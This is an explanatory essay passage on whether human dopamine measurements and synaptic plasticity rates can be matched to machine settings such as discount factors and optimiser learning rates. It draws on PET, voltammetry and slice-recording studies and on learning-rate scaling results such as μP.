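No instrument can directly measure the overall serotonin or dopamine level of a living human brain, so the serotonin levels assumed in the example of a thousand people would be hard to obtain. Researchers can scan healthy volunteers, which gives slow and indirect measures, or record from an electrode in a patient who is already having brain surgery, which gives fast readings from one tiny spot. Most of this work concerns dopamine.

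### What a brain scan measures

Positron emission tomography (PET) tracks where an injected radioactive tracer collects. The tracer FDOPA is a radioactive form of the substance from which neurons make dopamine. Neurons take it up, an enzyme converts it, and the neurons store the product. The rate of this build-up is called the dopamine synthesis capacity. A capacity of 0.01 per minute means that each minute a region traps an amount of tracer equal to about 1% of that in a reference region with very little dopamine. According to *Ventral Striatal Dopamine Synthesis Capacity Predicts Financial Extravagance in Parkinson's Disease*, this rate reflects the enzyme's activity and the neurons' storage capacity. It doesn't measure how much dopamine the neurons release.

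Van den Bosch, Hezemans and colleagues (2023) scanned 94 healthy adults, with an average age of about 23, for *Evidence for absence of links between striatal dopamine synthesis capacity*, the largest of the synthesis studies discussed here. Across the middle half of the group, synthesis capacity in the striatum varied by about 0.003 per minute. Earlier studies that scanned people twice found the measure fairly stable, even over two years.

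Other tracers bind to dopamine receptors, the molecules through which neurons detect dopamine. They are used to measure binding potential, the unitless ratio of tracer attached to receptors to tracer loose in the tissue. Castrellon, Seaman and colleagues (2019), in *Individual Differences in Dopamine Are Associated with Reward Discounting in Clinical Groups*, measured it for the D2-like family of receptors in healthy adults aged 18 to 83. The table gives means and standard deviations.

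| Region | People | Binding potential, uncorrected | Binding potential, corrected for blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caudate (striatum) | 109 | 16.2 ± 3.5 | 26.1 ± 5.5 |
| Putamen (striatum) | 109 | 22.8 ± 3.4 | 33.0 ± 5.0 |
| Ventral striatum | 109 | 18.6 ± 3.3 | 37.6 ± 8.4 |
| Thalamus | 144 | 2.3 ± 0.6 | 2.7 ± 0.6 |
| Hippocampus | 144 | 1.1 ± 0.3 | 1.4 ± 0.5 |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 144 | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 0.9 ± 0.4 |

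PET scanners blur small regions into their surroundings, and the last column gives values after researchers have tried to correct for this. If we define the human range as the mean plus or minus two standard deviations, the range for the caudate runs from about 9 to 23 without the correction and from 15 to 37 with it. A person with the average corrected value of 26 would be outside the uncorrected range.

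The tracer also affects the measured binding potential. In the thalamus, the mean was 2.45 in a group scanned with the tracer fallypride (average age 49) and 3.50 in another group scanned with the tracer FLB 457 (average age 48). The two groups' brains are unlikely to differ that much. Binding potential depends on the brain, the tracer and the method of analysis, so anyone reporting a human range has to specify all three.

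Both research teams also excluded smokers and anyone with a history of psychiatric illness, among others, so these figures come from a healthier group than the general population.

PET can also give a rough measure of dopamine release. Dopamine competes with some tracers for the same receptors, so if tracer binding falls while a volunteer does a task, dopamine has probably risen. *Reward, motivation and brain imaging in human healthy participants* reviews studies that used this method during games with rewards. But PET collects its data over many minutes, so it can't isolate a single burst of dopamine, which may last only a second or so.

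### Recording during brain surgery

Researchers need an electrode to catch the bursts. In fast-scan cyclic voltammetry, they place a thin carbon fibre in the brain and change its voltage rapidly and repeatedly. Molecules near the tip react and produce a small current, whose shape depends on which chemicals are present and in what amounts. *Sub-Second Dopamine Detection in Human Striatum* (Kishida, Sandberg and colleagues, 2011) showed in one patient that this could work during surgery. Later versions from the neuroscientist Read Montague's group give ten readings per second.

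*Caudate serotonin signaling during social exchange distinguishes essential tremor and Parkinson's disease* (Hartle, Kishida and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network to convert the measured current into concentrations. The network was trained on recordings from solutions with known contents, at concentrations up to about 2,500 nanomolar (billionths of a mole per litre). Its typical error was 35 nanomolar for dopamine, 42 for noradrenaline and 23 for serotonin. The network does not estimate acetylcholine, the fourth chemical in Doya's scheme.

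Nobody puts electrodes into healthy people for this purpose, so the samples are small groups of patients. *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals* (2016) included 17 people with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. *Sub-second Dopamine and Serotonin Signaling in Human Striatum during Perceptual Decision-Making* included five patients, and *Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra track social context* included four. These samples are too small to establish a human range for any measured quantity.

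The patients in the 2016 study bet on a market whose price rose or fell. Dopamine in the striatum combined the reward prediction error with a second error, which measured how much better or worse the outcome could have been. For example, someone with $100 who stakes $20 gains $2 if the price rises by 10%, but would have gained $10 by staking everything. The paper leaves open whether this combined signal is normal or comes from an unknown type of dopamine neuron. PsychiatryOnline reported that Montague acknowledged the results might not hold for healthy people, but expected them to because Parkinson's disease leaves decision making largely intact.

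His group's later work makes that expectation look doubtful. Sands, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Sub-second fluctuations in extracellular dopamine encode reward and punishment prediction errors*, recorded from three patients with essential tremor, a movement disorder that probably spares the dopamine system, and found that dopamine did track both reward and punishment prediction errors. Hartle and colleagues then compared the two diseases directly, in 12 people with Parkinson's and 6 with essential tremor, who accepted or rejected offers to split $20. In the tremor patients, dopamine was higher and serotonin lower for better-than-expected offers than for worse-than-expected ones. The Parkinson's patients showed no such pattern.

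Yet the two groups rejected disappointing offers about equally often and reported similar feelings about them. With 18 patients, a small difference in behaviour could easily go unnoticed, and only the serotonin difference between the groups was statistically robust. Still, the comparison is another reason not to infer people's chemistry from their behaviour.

In October 2026 the same group reported a way to record fast dopamine signals in healthy people through the nose. Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, measured dopamine in the tissue that detects smells. As people learned, the dopamine peaks moved from the reward to the cue that predicted it, as a prediction error signal should. This method may eventually make large samples possible, but someone would still have to show how dopamine concentrations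 in the nose relate to those in the striatum.

### Why one number per person is not enough

Suppose that one person's dopamine stays at 50 nanomolar all day, while another's stays at 40 but jumps to 140 for a tenth of the time (the figures are invented). Both average 50, but if bursts carry prediction errors, only the second person is receiving them. As with noradrenaline, the average doesn't show this difference, yet machines built to match the two people would learn very differently.

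A measurement from one brain region is also an imperfect guide to other regions. Van den Bosch and colleagues found that people with a high dopamine synthesis capacity in one part of the striatum tended to have a high capacity in other parts. The correlations were strong, between 0.65 and 0.79, but even at 0.79 one region accounts for only about 62% of the variation in another. Fast dopamine signals also differ between regions. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* reports that the part of the striatum involved in habits showed large signals mainly after outcomes, without the large response to cues seen elsewhere. Noradrenaline plays a minimal role in the striatum, so it has to be measured in other regions. *Noradrenaline tracks emotional modulation of attention in human amygdala* did this with electrodes that doctors had already implanted in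 epilepsy patients.

The same amount of dopamine can also have different effects depending on the receptors it binds to. One proposal is that D1 receptors in the prefrontal cortex help people hold their attention steady, while D2 receptors in the striatum help them switch. A person's dopamine could then be high for one purpose and low for the other.

The different PET measures don't seem to be interchangeable. Van den Bosch and colleagues list studies that compared synthesis capacity with receptor availability in the same people. One study of 14 people found a negative correlation, and three studies of 12 to 29 people each found none. Another, of 40 people, found a positive correlation, but no link between synthesis capacity and the amount of dopamine released. So it isn't clear which of these measurements, if any, a machine's "dopamine level" should match.

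### Do people with more dopamine behave differently?

If a dopamine measure corresponded to a machine setting, people who differ on that measure should behave differently. Early studies suggested that they do. Two of them, with 11 and 22 participants, reported correlations of 0.6 or more between dopamine synthesis capacity and working memory, the ability to keep information in mind and use it.

Van den Bosch and colleagues tested this in their 94 volunteers. Synthesis capacity had correlations between −0.07 and 0.04 with two measures of working memory, and between −0.05 and −0.01 with impulsivity, which 66 of the volunteers rated in a questionnaire. Blink rate, which some researchers use as a cheap substitute for a scan, did little better. The highest correlation, 0.18, was with a questionnaire on sensitivity to reward, and it wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number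 of tests. Predicting each person's synthesis capacity from any of these traits was less accurate than guessing the group average for everyone.

The sample was large enough to detect a correlation of 0.25 about 80% of the time, so the strong links in the early studies were probably due to chance. The researchers showed how easily this happens by drawing random subsets of 15 people from their own data. In these subsets, the correlation between blink rate and dopamine synthesis in one region could fall anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6.

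Synthesis capacity may still be relevant to behaviour. In subsets of the same volunteers, it was related to how much they valued mental effort and to how far the average reward affected the speed of their responses. These measures come from many trials of a task, so they may capture differences that a questionnaire misses. But most of those analyses used fewer than 50 people, and van den Bosch and colleagues say their predictive value still needs testing on new data.

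Castrellon and colleagues studied discounting, which should map directly onto a setting. Volunteers chose between smaller sums of real money sooner and larger sums later. In the 109 people with striatal scans, the correlation between receptor availability and choosing the sooner reward was 0.03. When the researchers pooled their results with earlier PET studies, for a total of 307 people in 12 samples, they again found little relationship in healthy people.

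In patients, the relationship between dopamine and discounting depended on the illness. Among people with addictions, those with lower dopamine measures discounted more, while among people with Parkinson's disease, obesity or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, those with higher measures did. A single formula for converting dopamine measures into discounting could not fit both groups.

Drugs that act on dopamine can nevertheless change discounting. In *Dopamine D2/3- and μ-opioid receptor antagonists reduce cue-induced responding and reward impulsivity*, people who took amisulpride, which blocks D2-like receptors, chose the smaller immediate reward less often than people on placebo. A drug changes a brain that has had no time to adjust, whereas someone who has always had few receptors may have compensated in other ways. So we can't use the effect of changing dopamine within one person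 to predict how two people will differ.

### When the same dose helps one person and harms another

Even within one person, more dopamine doesn't always have the same effect. For some abilities, performance seems to follow an inverted U, rising with dopamine up to an optimum and then falling. According to *Antipsychotic medications and cognitive functioning in bipolar disorder*, a 2011 review by Roshan Cools and Mark D'Esposito concluded that different abilities have different optimal levels, so the effect of a change depends on the person's starting level.

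Some simple arithmetic shows the consequences. Let D be a person's dopamine in arbitrary units, and suppose that the score on a memory test is

score = 100 − (D − 50)² / 10

so that the best level is 50. Ann starts at 35 and scores 77.5. Ben starts at 50 and scores 100. Both take a drug that adds 15. Ann is now at 50 and scores 100, while Ben is at 65 and scores 77.5. The same dose has helped one and harmed the other by the same amount, and a study that averaged the two would report no effect.

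The curve also makes it impossible to infer a level from a score, because a score of 77.5 could mean a level of 35 or 65. If another task has its optimum at 65, the same dose improves both people's performance, so whether either person's dopamine level is "good" depends on the task.

The best evidence for the curve comes from monkeys. *The Signaling and Pharmacology of the Dopamine D1 Receptor* describes experiments in which drugs that blocked D1-type receptors in the prefrontal cortex impaired working memory, as did drugs that stimulated them. The evidence in people is less direct. *Paradoxical dopaminergic drug effects in extraversion* reports that sulpiride, another drug that blocks D2-like receptors, sped up one personality group on a working memory task and slowed another. It also notes that researchers often bring in the inverted U only after seeing the results. Unless someone has measured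 the starting level, they can explain almost any result by saying that people the drug helped must have started low and people it harmed must have started high.

PET could supply the starting level, but the evidence so far is weak. *Neuromodulation of prefrontal cortex cognitive function in primates* cites two small PET studies for the link between working memory and baseline dopamine synthesis, and notes the need for larger ones. Van den Bosch and colleagues have since run a larger study and found no link, though they used a different tracer.

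Not every ability follows the curve. *Prefrontal dopamine and behavioral flexibility* (Floresco, 2013) reviews research, much of it in rats, on switching from one rule to another. Too little activity at dopamine receptors impairs this switching, but unusually strong stimulation does not appear to. Floresco therefore proposed a family of curves instead of a single one.

### A drug that changed how people adjust their learning rate

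The clearest recent test of baseline dependence used methamphetamine, which raises dopamine and noradrenaline. In *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance*, Kirschner, Molla and colleagues (2025) gave 94 healthy young adults 20 milligrams of the drug on one day and a placebo on another, without telling them which was which. Everyone had done the task on an earlier day without any pill. This avoided a common problem by letting the researchers sort people by a baseline that was independent of the comparison between drug and placebo.

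On each trial a symbol appeared, and the participant chose whether to gamble on it. A gamble won or lost 10 points. Some symbols were good bets and others bad ones, and the odds changed every 30 to 35 trials. Even a good symbol lost 20% or 30% of the time, so participants had to learn quickly after a real change but ignore an occasional unlucky result.

Across the whole group, the drug made no clear difference to the points people earned. In the half with lower baseline scores, the average rose from 444 points on placebo to 523 on methamphetamine. In the higher-scoring half, it went from 960 to 951. This resembles the story of Ann and Ben, except that the higher-scoring half, unlike Ben, got no worse. The lower half's improvement narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. It was clearer in the later trials after a change when the odds were less predictable, with correct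 choices rising from 69% to 74%.

The researchers fitted a more elaborate version of the lever agent to the choices. In their model, the learning rate rises after a surprise, and a parameter called eta determines how strongly. When eta is high, one unlucky loss can make the agent abandon a good symbol. Methamphetamine lowered eta from 0.33 to 0.24 in the lower-performing half of the group. In the better-performing half, eta fell from 0.26 to 0.23, which could be chance. The inverse temperature and the other parameters did not change detectably. In simulations, agents with a low or middling eta did best, which would explain why the people who started with a high eta had the most to gain.

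This is one of the closest links yet between a human drug effect and something a machine could contain. But eta controls how the learning rate changes, so matching a person's average learning rate would not capture it. The evidence that the effect on eta depends on baseline is also weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the direct test of whether the two halves responded differently gave only a marginal result (p = 0.08).

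The study also did not measure anyone's dopamine, so its results relate a dose in milligrams, rather than a dopamine concentration, to a change in a fitted parameter. "Baseline" meant a score on the task, which can be low for many reasons.

### From a measurement to a setting

To test a conversion rule for discounting, for example, researchers would measure a concentration or a binding potential in one group of people, estimate their discount factors from their choices, fit a formula relating the two, and check whether it predicts the discount factors of a new group. No one appears to have done this in humans, though the literature is too large to be certain.

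The neural network of Hartle and colleagues converts measurements into concentrations with a known error, but it does not convert concentrations into machine values. *A dopamine gradient controls access to distributed working memory* goes further in one respect, because it uses a map of D1 receptors in the monkey brain to set how strongly dopamine acts in each area of a simulated cortex, which then reproduces the inverted U. However, the receptor data would have no obvious place in a learning system without those areas. In honey bees, Sands, Lei and colleagues (2026) found in *Octopamine and tyramine dynamics predict learning rate phenotypes during associative conditioning* that the changing levels of these two related chemicals predict how fast a bee learns. A similar result in people would be a good start on a conversion rule.

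Someone could fit a formula to the existing human data. Castrellon's 109 volunteers chose the sooner reward about 47% of the time, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. If we take the correlation of 0.03 at face value and fit a straight line, a person two standard deviations above the average in receptor binding should choose the sooner reward only about 1 percentage point more often than average. The whole human range of binding would therefore convert to a range of roughly 46% to 49%. Assuming a bell curve, only about one volunteer in 25 would fall within that range, so a machine could behave like almost any of the volunteers and still fail a test based on it.

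The auditor could avoid this by matching ranks instead, pairing the highest binding with the highest rate of impatient choices, the second highest with the second highest, and so on. The converted range would then be as wide as the real one, but only because it was taken directly from the choices, and the scans would have added nothing to it. The rule would also be wrong about most individuals. For example, it would assign the most impatient setting to the volunteer with the most available receptors, even if she had waited for the larger reward every time.

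## Is there one rate of synaptic plasticity that matches a learning rate?

Learning rates look easier to match than neuromodulator levels, because machines and brains both have connections that strengthen and weaken as they learn. If neuroscientists could measure how fast human synapses change, perhaps engineers could make a machine's weights change at the same speed.

"How fast" can refer to three quantities: the optimiser's learning rate, the behavioural learning rate, and the change in strength at a single synapse after a particular pattern of activity.

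| Quantity | What it measures | How researchers find it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic change | How much stronger or weaker one connection becomes | They record a neuron's response before and after stimulation | 139% of the starting strength after 100 pairings |
| Optimiser learning rate | The multiplier on each change to a machine's weights | They read it in the code | 0.001 |
| Behavioural learning rate | The fraction of a prediction error by which an expectation moves | They fit a model to choices | 0.3 |

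Only the behavioural learning rate has the same form in people and machines. To compare plasticity itself, we need a rule for converting between synaptic change and the optimiser's learning rate.

### How much one synapse changes

To measure plasticity, researchers often keep a thin slice of an animal's brain alive in a dish. They stimulate the fibres leading to a neuron and record the size of its electrical response, which they treat as a measure of the connection's strength. Then they apply a pattern of stimulation and record the response again. If the response is still larger after half an hour or more, they call the change long-term potentiation (LTP). They call a lasting decrease long-term depression (LTD).

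Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. At many synapses, the order and spacing of these spikes determine whether the connection strengthens or weakens, which is called spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). *Synaptopodin is required for long-term depression at Schaffer collateral-CA1 synapses* gives typical values for a much-studied connection in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. After 100 pairings in which an input arrived 10 milliseconds before the neuron fired, the connection rose to 139% of its starting strength. When the neuron fired 25 milliseconds before the input, the connection fell to 72%.

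The first figure works out to an increase of about 0.33% per pairing if every pairing strengthens the connection by the same proportion. But this rate depends heavily on how the experimenter delivers the pairings.

Dembitskaya, Valtcheva and colleagues (2026), in *Irregular and bursty neuronal firing extend spike-timing dependent plasticity window*, studied connections from the cortex to the striatum in slices of rat brain and found the reverse of the usual order. With one pairing per second, the connection strengthened to 131% of baseline when the neuron fired about 13 milliseconds before the input, and weakened to 74% when the input came about 23 milliseconds before the neuron fired. Gaps of around 50 or 200 milliseconds produced no measurable change. Other researchers have found the usual order at these connections after blocking GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter.

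The team then kept the 100 pairings but changed their spacing. At ten pairings per second, the connection strengthened whatever the order of the spikes. When the pairings averaged one per second but came at irregular intervals, which is closer to how neurons fire in a living animal, the weakening disappeared. A gap of about 50 milliseconds, which had no effect before, now strengthened the connection to 127% of its starting strength.

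A fairly simple model reproduced the results for regular pairings and predicted these effects of irregularity. In the model, each spike raises the calcium level at the synapse. Calcium above one threshold weakens the connection, and calcium above a higher threshold strengthens it. The calcium decays with a time constant of 67 milliseconds, so pairings in quick succession add to the calcium left from earlier ones. The model still has twelve parameters, including separate rates for strengthening and weakening, so an engineer would have no single learning rate to copy even for this one type of synapse.

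### Learning in one lap

Animals often need to connect events that are seconds apart, a gap much longer than the usual STDP window, and behavioural-timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP) may help them do it. Its discoverers recorded from the hippocampus of mice running laps on a treadmill. Many neurons there are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. A silent neuron could become a place cell after a plateau potential, an unusually long electrical event in the branches that receive its inputs. The plateau strengthened inputs that were active in the seconds before or after it. When plateaus occurred naturally, an average of 1.4 laps with a plateau was enough to form a place cell.

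Just five pairings of an input and an artificial plateau then reproduced the effect in brain slices. When the two coincided, the connection became about three times as strong. The strengthening was smaller at longer gaps but still detectable when the input came nearly 4 seconds before the plateau or more than 2 seconds after it. If we again assume equal proportional steps, each pairing strengthened the connection by about 26%, nearly 80 times the STDP figure. Both figures come from the same set of connections in the hippocampus, although the laboratories and methods differed.

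The size of the change also depends on the connection's current strength. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* reports that BTSP strengthens weak inputs and weakens strong ones, so a percentage change measured at a weak synapse can't be applied to a strong one. Similarly, a reward of 0.5 raises the lever agent's estimate if it is 0.2 but lowers it if it is 0.8.

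Fast changes in single neurons can also look slow when averaged over many neurons. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* found that previously silent neurons in mice acquired their preferred places within a single lap, but only after an average of about 23 laps. If different neurons change on different laps, the average over all of them will rise gradually. Someone who saw only the average could conclude that the hippocampus has a low learning rate.

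### Rates that vary with region and age

Many neuroscientists think that the hippocampus learns quickly and the neocortex, the brain's large outer sheet, learns slowly, and that this division is useful. Fast learning can store a single event, such as where you parked this morning. Slow learning can average over many events, for example to learn which streets usually have spaces, without the latest event overwriting what was learned from the others. A brain-like machine might need at least two learning rates for the same reason.

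Even this division is only approximate. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology*, published in September 2026, lists as an open question whether BTSP operates outside its original part of the hippocampus. And *Heterosynaptic plasticity of the visuo-auditory projection requires cholecystokinin released from entorhinal cortex* reports fairly fast plasticity in the neocortex. Five pairings strengthened a connection there even though the input came 200 milliseconds before the neuron fired, far beyond the traditional limit of 20 milliseconds. This happened only when cholecystokinin, a small protein-like molecule that some neurons release, was present. The connection's learning rate could therefore be zero or substantial, depending on whether other neurons had released the molecule.

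Plasticity also changes with age, most notably in critical periods, when experience has unusually large and lasting effects. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that when they closed one eye of a young kitten, its visual cortex came to respond almost entirely to the other eye, but closing an adult cat's eye had little effect.

Development can change the rule for plasticity as well as its rate. *Astrocyte-mediated switch in spike timing-dependent plasticity during hippocampal development* (Falcón-Moya, Pérez-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2020) describes a switch that depends on astrocytes, star-shaped cells that support neurons. A human range for plasticity must therefore specify the brain region and age it covers. Applying that range to a machine also requires deciding the machine's age, which may be unclear because it could have had a century of simulated experience in its first month.

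### What researchers have measured in people

Most of these experiments used rats or mice, because researchers can't take brain slices from healthy people. But surgeons sometimes have to remove cortex to treat epilepsy or tumours, and patients can agree to let researchers keep that tissue alive for experiments. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, a review from December 2025, reports that human synapses show both LTP and STDP. It also notes that such recordings remain rare and that the patients vary in age, sex and medical history.

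Changes in synaptic strength don't always last. *Membrane potential states gate synaptic consolidation in human neocortical tissue* describes recordings from 27 pairs of connected human neurons. The researchers made both neurons in each pair fire rapidly, nine times over five minutes. Afterwards the connections averaged 187% of their starting strength, but 15 to 20 minutes later the average was only 108%, an increase that could be due to chance. Only some connections showed a clear, lasting increase. The estimated size of the change therefore depends on which synapse researchers measure and how long they wait.

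Rodent data can't simply replace missing human data. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that the timing rules for strengthening or weakening synapses in the upper layers of the cortex differ between humans and rodents. Age also matters in human tissue. The 2025 review describes a form of timing-dependent strengthening, linked to signals from astrocytes, in neurons from young patients, while neurons from elderly patients lack the electrical currents that accompany it.

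The review also describes experiments on acetylcholine, the neuromodulator that Doya and Byrnes link to the learning rate. In the deep layers of human and mouse prefrontal cortex, acetylcholine promotes LTP. In the upper layers it tends to suppress LTP, because it excites inhibitory neurons there. If acetylcholine sets the learning rate, then more of it raises the rate in the deep layers and tends to lower it in the upper layers, about a millimetre away.

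Even if we had a reliable percentage for how much human synapses strengthen, we could not infer from it how fast a person learns. The review cites a model of a human neuron in the upper cortex that receives 20,000 to 30,000 excitatory synapses and fires when about 134 of them are active together. If one synapse strengthens by 39%, the neuron still needs about 134 active synapses to fire, but if all the active synapses strengthen by that much, about 96 are enough (assuming that inputs simply add up). The effect of a given change at one synapse therefore depends on what the others do, and the same is true of weights in an artificial neural network.

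### One function, two learning rates

Most artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates each weight's gradient, or how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The optimiser, the part of the program that changes the weights, uses the gradient and the learning rate to calculate how far to move each weight.

For synaptic change to play the same role, synapses would need to follow something like a gradient. Researchers have long disputed whether they do. In *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026) tested one way it could work. (Co-author Randall O'Reilly also co-wrote the 2017 paper on reasoning about neuromorphic AGI.) In theory, the change in a synapse's activity over a fraction of a second can closely approximate the gradient. The researchers stimulated synapses in slices of mouse hippocampus for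 two periods of 100 milliseconds. The connections strengthened when activity went from low to high and weakened when the order was reversed.

If this hypothesis holds up, the amount of synaptic change for a given change in activity might be a fairly close counterpart to the optimiser learning rate. But matching the direction of a gradient is weaker evidence than matching its size, and the hypothesis is about the neocortex, not the hippocampus.

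Even then, we would need to know what the machine's number means. Consider two very small networks, each with one weight:

y = wx

y = 10ux

Here x is the input, y is the output, and w and u are the weights. The networks can compute the same functions. If w is 0.5 and u is 0.05, both turn an input of 2 into an output of 1.

Now train them with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest common optimiser, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Let e be the error, the target minus the output, and let η be the optimiser learning rate. When the training aims to reduce half the squared error, the first weight changes by

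Δw = ηex

and since y = wx, the output changes by ηex². In the second network, the factor of 10 makes the gradient ten times larger, so

Δu = 10ηex

Multiplying this change by 10x again gives a change in the output of 100ηex². The factor of 10 appears twice because it scales both the size of the step and the step's effect on the output.

Suppose both networks start at zero, with an input of 1, a target of 1 and an η of 0.005. After one step, the first network's output is 0.005 and the second's is 0.5. In behavioural terms, the first has removed 0.5% of its error and the second has removed half. If η were 0.03, the first would remove 3% of its error, while the second would overshoot the target and double its error with every step.

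Adam, another popular optimiser, gives a different ratio. It divides each gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so a weight's step is roughly η however large the gradient is, and the factor of 10 counts only once.

| Optimiser, with η = 0.005 | First change in output, y = wx | First change in output, y = 10ux | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.005 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Adam | about 0.005 | about 0.05 | 10 |

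*Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, gives the general rule. If a designer multiplies the fixed multiplier on a set of weights by θ and divides the starting weights by θ, the network computes the same function as before. To keep it the same throughout training, the designer must also divide the learning rate by θ² with SGD or by θ with Adam. Suppose a regulator required optimiser learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01. A designer using SGD with a rate of 0.5 could comply by applying this rule with θ = 10, which lowers the rate to 0.005, and the machine would learn exactly as before.

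Weight normalisation, which Tim Salimans and Diederik Kingma introduced in 2016, causes a related problem. It splits a neuron's set of incoming weights into a length and a direction:

w = g × v/|v|

where g is a number that fixes the length, v is a list of adjustable numbers, and |v| is the length of that list viewed as an arrow. Making v ten times longer has no effect on the output, because the formula divides by |v|. But it makes the gradient ten times smaller, and a step of any given size now turns the arrow only a tenth as far. With SGD, the direction therefore changes 100 times more slowly at the same η.

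This can happen without anyone intending it. Each SGD step on v is at right angles to the arrow, so by Pythagoras it makes the arrow slightly longer. Unless something else shortens the arrow, the network's learning slows down while the learning rate in the code stays the same.

### Wider networks and other optimisers

The effect of a learning rate also depends on the network's width, which is the number of units in each layer. If a thousand units all shift a little in the same direction, their effects on the next layer add up, so the same change to each weight has a larger total effect in a wide network than in a narrow one.

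*Tensor Programs V* tested networks of different widths that classified small photographs. As the width rose from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. At the narrowest network's best rate, the widest network performed very badly or failed to learn at all.

Their solution, the maximal update parametrisation (μP), scales each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that an update changes the units' activity by roughly the same amount at any large width. They say this ensures that the learning rate "plays the same role" as the network grows. With μP, the rate that worked best at a width of 128 also worked best at 8,192. They tuned a language model with 40 million weights using a version of the method, then copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning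 took only 7% as much compute as the training.

This rule successfully converts settings, but only between similar artificial networks. The researchers warn that the settings may not carry over to different data or tasks. Some settings that prevent a network from memorising its data don't transfer either.

This also makes it harder to say what *the* learning rate of a network is. In the photograph example, the network of width 8,192 is 64 times as wide as the one of width 128. With SGD, μP multiplies the first layer's learning rate by 64, leaves the middle layer's unchanged and divides the last layer's by 64. The first layer's rate therefore rises 4,096-fold relative to the last layer's, although the scaling is meant to keep the network's learning the same.

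Some optimisers make part of this correction automatically. *Tensor Programs V* notes that the designers of T5, a family of language models, used the same settings for models from 220 million to 11 billion weights, while the designers of GPT-3 had to lower the learning rate for larger models. The paper suggests that the choice of optimiser may partly explain this. T5 used Adafactor, an optimiser that scales each update to the size of the weights, and GPT-3 used Adam. To interpret a learning rate, then, we need to know the optimiser, the multipliers, the width and often the layer.

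A learning rate could also make a machine more humanlike without matching anything in a brain. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative proposal by the writer Gwern, suggests training enormous networks on small, varied datasets while repeatedly raising the learning rate to very high values. The high rates would knock the network out of solutions based on memorising until it found one that generalised as people do. Like people, the network would also forget details. The proposal has not been tested at the scale it describes, and Gwern chooses the rates for their effect, not to match how fast synapses change. If it worked, moving the learning rate further from any plausible biological value might make a network more humanlike.

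### A learner with frozen weights

A machine can learn with an optimiser learning rate of zero. Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind showed this in 2018 with a recurrent network, whose activity at each moment feeds into its activity at the next. DeepMind's *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* summarises the work.

The researchers first trained the network on many related tasks, using rewards to adjust its weights. Then they froze the weights and gave it new tasks of the same kind. One was based on a 1940s experiment in which Harry Harlow showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, only one of which brought food. The monkeys saw each pair six times, with the left and right positions shuffled, before moving on to a new pair. They eventually learned to guess on the first trial and then stick with whichever object brought food. The trained network did much the same with images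 it had never seen, even though its weights were frozen.

A single unit is enough to see how this is possible. Let h be its activity, and suppose that one connection feeds 0.7 of that activity back to the unit while another adds 0.3 of the latest reward, r:

h ← 0.7h + 0.3r

We can rearrange this as

h ← h + 0.3(r − h)

which is the lever agent's update rule with an α of 0.3. If h starts at 0 and a reward of 1 arrives, h becomes 0.3, and after a second reward it becomes 0.51. The unit is learning to expect reward, but the 0.7 and the 0.3 are ordinary weights that stay fixed throughout.

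In a large network, training might spread the 0.3 over thousands of weights, so a programmer who searched the code would not find it. The code would contain the optimiser's learning rate, perhaps 0.001, which governed the original training and no longer has any effect. Large language models adapt in a loosely similar way when they learn the meaning of an invented word from the text they are given.

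DeepMind proposes that the brain also works this way, with dopamine slowly adjusting the connections of the prefrontal cortex over many tasks and the activity of the trained cortex handling fast learning within each task. In simulations, this arrangement can produce animal-like learning. But a brain that quickly changed its synapses could make the same choices, so the simulations don't show that people learn this way.

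A brain-like AGI would probably keep changing its weights while it ran, as a brain keeps changing its synapses. But it could still do much of its fast learning through changes in activity alone. An engineer who matched its rate of weight change to human plasticity might therefore have little control over how fast it learned from rewards.

### When the world keeps changing

People also adjust their behavioural learning rates, as the model in the methamphetamine study assumed. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, Behrens and colleagues (2007) had volunteers choose repeatedly between two options. The odds of a reward stayed the same in one part of the task, while in another the better option changed every 30 or 40 trials. The volunteers' estimated learning rates were higher when the odds kept changing, and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the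 front of the brain, tracked how changeable the odds were.

The adjustment makes sense because a higher α helps an agent respond to change but makes its estimates less accurate when the odds are steady. If an option's chance of reward suddenly falls from 80% to 20%, an agent with an α of 0.1 will need about seven outcomes, on average, to bring its estimate below 50%, while an agent with an α of 0.3 will need only two. But while the odds stay at 80%, random outcomes make the faster agent's estimate vary with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for the slower agent.

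Wang and colleagues gave their network a version of this task and found that it also learned faster when the odds were unstable, even though its weights were still frozen. This can happen because one part of a recurrent network's activity can control how strongly new information affects another part. If some units are active when recent outcomes have been surprising, they can increase the influence of the next reward. The 0.3 in the one-unit example would then vary with recent outcomes.

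The network and the volunteers may therefore both pass the effect test for this task, although we can't tell whether they do it in the same way. An experimenter might fit the lever agent's rule to the choices of each and find the same values for both, with an α of 0.1 in the stable part and 0.3 in the changeable part (invented figures). She couldn't tell from these values whether the volunteers' synapses had changed at all. She also couldn't use them to set an optimiser learning rate, because the network produces them with that rate at zero.

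### Change in output per experience

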